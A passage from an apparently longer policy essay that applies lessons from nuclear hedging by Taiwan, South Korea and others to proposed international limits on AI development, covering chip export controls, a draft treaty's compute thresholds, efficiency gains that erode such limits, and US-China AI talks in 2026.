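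Some explanations for hedging involve neither pressure nor danger. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow argues that treaty members are more likely to comply when few others cheat, and that widespread violations make cheating more attractive. He finds support in Japan's deliberations and in statistical tests of weapons programmes among members. Switzerland fits this argument well, since its officers wanted threshold status in case the treaty collapsed and lost interest as it survived. Taiwan does not, because it built its hot cell in the 1980s, when outsiders knew of few violations by NPT members and the treaty looked healthier than it had a decade earlier.

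The comparison has only nine main cases and three extra ones, so a single new document could change it. The most useful would be Taiwanese records from the mid-1980s showing why Chiang Ching-kuo's government returned to weapons work. If officials wrote about the lost defence treaty or China's growing forces, threat would explain the worst relapse in the sample, but if they wrote about the humiliation of 1977 and the need to keep Americans out of their laboratories, the path into restraint would have mattered.

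## What the nuclear record implies for AI restraint under pressure

Researchers and some officials have begun to discuss limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and several of their proposals would rely on pressure, which the United States used against the nuclear weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. No state has yet agreed under threat to stop developing AI, so the nuclear cases can only suggest how a state might behave after doing so. Even in those cases the effect of pressure is uncertain, because the states threatened were mostly ones that already had strong reasons to hedge.

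Developers train a modern AI model on thousands of specialised chips, which process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform. Larger runs and better training methods have generally produced more capable models. The same chips can then run the trained model for customers, which engineers call inference.

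### What pressure on AI could look like

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for the most advanced models. Washington has not publicly offered to lift them if China stops developing such models, so the controls are closer to the supplier refusals of the 1970s than to the threats against Seoul and Taipei.

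American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A year after the Biden rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. The revision caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

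The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. It requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert chips. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a conditional threat aimed at the operators rather than Beijing.

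Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects such a system to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place it in a monitored facility.

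The United States and China would run this system together, each with a veto, so their restraint would be mutual. Other countries would face something closer to coercion. A state that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. If it still worked towards superintelligence, members could disrupt its work. The draft also offers states a reason to join, since members could keep buying and using chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

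*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats between rivals instead of a treaty. It describes a standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that seeks sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The demand is narrower than MIRI's, since a state may keep its chips, models and researchers as long as it does not race for dominance. If the scheme worked, every major power would therefore keep a hedge.

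Sabotage may leave doubt about what survived, as the 2025 bombing of Iran did. A government that expects sabotage also has reason to hide or bury its data centres, and rivals would then find it harder to judge whether it was racing.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has publicly demanded that the other stop developing AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White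 House said the dialogue would meet by November. It is unclear whether it did.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

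The published terms cover warnings, testing and military use but do not limit what either country may train. The dispute over chips continues, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. As of early December 2026, the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month.

### What an AI hedge would consist of

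A state or firm would be hedging on AI if it agreed to stop some kind of AI development but deliberately kept the means to resume it fairly quickly, without having decided to do so. The nuclear distinction between hedging and latency applies here too. A country with large data centres can train powerful models whatever its government intends, but it is hedging only if someone keeps that capacity to preserve the option of resuming.

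| What could remain | Could outsiders remove it? | Could outsiders inspect it? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Yes | Yes, with access to the site | Enrichment plant |
| Small chip clusters | Only if they find them | With difficulty | Laboratory experiments |
| Chip factories | Yes, and rebuilding would take years | Yes | Plants that make centrifuges |
| Stored model weights | Not reliably, because copies are easy to make | Only copies that the owner declares | Weapon design files |
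| Training methods | No | Partly, by checking the code of declared runs | Weapon design knowledge |
| Skilled staff | No | Through interviews and employment records | South Korea's former warhead designers |

Large clusters of chips are the closest AI equivalent to fissile material. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 H100 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. Chip factories are easier to watch because there are so few. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them.

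Weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Some developers have published their weights for anyone to download. Because nobody can recall these models, the MIRI draft is meant only to prevent large modifications, by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. The American government moved away from controlling weights when its November rule deleted the export category that covered them.

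Inspectors of AI work would also lack the physical traces that nuclear inspectors can find. Two particles of irradiated uranium helped expose South Korea's plutonium experiment, but copying a file leaves no comparable residue in a building, so inspectors would depend on computer records that the owner could alter.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research that the treaty would ban. They propose that American and Chinese officials interview these people, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Such measures may discourage people from resuming banned research, but those people would still know how to do it.

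### What better methods do to a fixed limit

A limit on training operations weakens as methods improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. Published estimates vary, with some as high as about sixtyfold, partly because researchers measure different things. Some compare models of similar ability at different dates, and others try to isolate the effect of better algorithms.

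If progress multiplies efficiency by g each year, then after t years a run at a fixed limit of L operations achieves what L × g^t operations would have achieved at the start. The table applies this over three years to the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. The last column starts from Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations.

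| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | What 10^24 FLOP would then be worth | Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.4 days |

To hold capability constant at the sixfold rate, negotiators would have to lower the ban threshold to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years. That is below the treaty's current approval threshold, so its whole monitoring system would have to tighten.

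The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that it helps small and large runs equally, and that the research ban has no effect. It ignores faster chips, which shorten a run without changing its FLOP, and any gain from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A rate of 60 per year would give a gain of 216,000 after three years, which is hard to believe as a steady trend at every scale.

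Scher and colleagues propose banning some AI research because of this problem. If the ban cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the limit would weaken by a factor of only about 3.4 in three years. A single invention could still undo that improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

Nuclear limits are more durable than AI limits because physics determines most of the quantities. Making one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes as much enrichment work today as it did in 1970. Better centrifuges do that work with less electricity, which makes a plant easier to hide, but an inspector can still count kilograms. The technology creep in South Korea and Taiwan took decades of industrial growth, whereas an AI limit could lose most of its force within a few years.

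Plutonium remains usable for decades, but Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years. A hidden stock of chips would therefore become a weaker hedge if nobody could replace them. Better methods would have the opposite effect by making each remaining chip more useful.

### Which lessons carry over

Threats without reassurance may leave a government's original motive in place, as Taiwan's return to weapons work suggests. In AI, much of the motive is fear that a rival will get ahead. The United States cannot calm China's fear by promising to defend China, so the only convincing reassurance would be proof that American developers had stopped as well.

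Present policy offers no such proof. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Pressure on these terms would give Beijing a strong reason to keep whatever it could hide. The MIRI draft is better designed on this point because each side could check the other's data centres.

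Removing capacity should last longer than a pledge, but in AI it would eliminate only part of the hedge. Taiwan is not known to have resumed weapons work after its reactor closed in 1988. The AI equivalent would be closing chip factories and scrapping existing chips. Scher and colleagues write that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they reject this option because it would give up too much useful computing. Their treaty leaves the chips running under inspection, which is closer to the settlement Taiwan accepted in 1977. They acknowledge that a member could break out quickly, and the treaty relies on others to notice and intervene.

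Commercial use can hide intent more easily in AI than in nuclear energy. Taiwan's hot cell stood out because it had no civilian use, whereas a data centre that serves millions of customers during the day can train a model at night. A company may also build far more capacity than it currently needs because it expects demand to grow, so a data centre's size is weak evidence of motive.

Inspectors could partly get around this problem by limiting what the chips can do. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but not train large models. New methods could remove that difference. The MIRI draft, unlike the NPT, also avoids the question of motive by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

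The stronger power's reliability also matters, because a threat to withhold chips works only if the target expects to receive them when it complies. In less than two years, Washington proposed a worldwide rule, dropped it, relaxed controls on China and tightened them again. A government that expects to lose access anyway has more reason to develop its own supply. Bessent thinks China is doing this. He said it had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while trying to build its own. He may have been defending the policy, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

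Reliability would matter most to smaller countries that gave up training their own models in return for access to someone else's. Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections of its chip industry through an arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA and the United States. But the Executive Council they propose would include Beijing, which claims the island. Taiwan, which was coerced into nuclear restraint, would then have to open its most valuable industry to a system run partly by its main threat.

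### Where the comparison breaks down

Several authors think nuclear history is the wrong guide for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, argue that the first atomic bomb was an unmistakable event with immediate effects, while AI will have no equivalent moment because its effects depend on how people adopt it over many years. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, stress that AI has uses across the economy, and prefer rules for particular sectors.

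A nuclear hedger has not decided to build a bomb, and everyone knows roughly what building one means. If, as the first objection holds, no clear line separates ordinary AI from dangerous AI, an AI hedger can be defined only by a limit that negotiators chose. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous, which is why they set their thresholds low. They also say their treaty precedents show that such measures are possible, not that they will work.

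The objection about general use is weaker against controls on chips than against controls on software. Advanced chips are expensive, come from a few factories and are needed in large numbers, so governments can count them much as they count centrifuges. This argument is weaker if efficiency gains let small clusters do what only large ones can do now.

The civilian stakes are also much larger for AI. Sweden could give up the bomb and still buy reactor fuel, so restraint did little harm to its electricity industry. A country that stopped improving AI might lose productivity, medical research and exports, and its companies would press the government to resume. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, which would reduce these losses but not eliminate them.

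The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are rivals, whereas most of the nuclear cases involved a protector and a dependent ally. The United States was stronger than South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany when it pressed them, and it offered them protection in return. None of the nine states was a rival power that could have put similar pressure on the United States. The record is therefore better evidence of how an American ally or a smaller country might respond to limits on AI than of what China would do.

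Nobody offers a full substitute for AI capability. An ally under a nuclear guarantee could get much of the security of a bomb without building one. Access to a foreign AI model could provide many of the economic benefits of having one, but the supplier could withdraw it, and an ally might not trust it for military use. No government has promised to share advanced AI the way Washington extended its nuclear deterrent.

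An AI treaty might also have to meet a much higher standard. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after joining, yet many people consider the treaty a success because the number of nuclear-armed states stayed low. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence, built by anyone, could be as dangerous as a major nuclear war. If they are right, an agreement that worked as well as the NPT would still have failed.

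Private firms hold much of the relevant AI capacity, whereas governments owned or closely directed most nuclear programmes. There were exceptions, such as the South Korean laser scientists who enriched uranium without telling their own ministry. An AI company could hedge against its own government by keeping weights, training records or a research team in another country. It could also abandon a hedge sooner than a state would, as German power companies did with the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant.

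Inspecting firms would therefore be as important as inspecting states. The American government has started with voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They do not require any company to stop training, give up chips or account for its stored weights.
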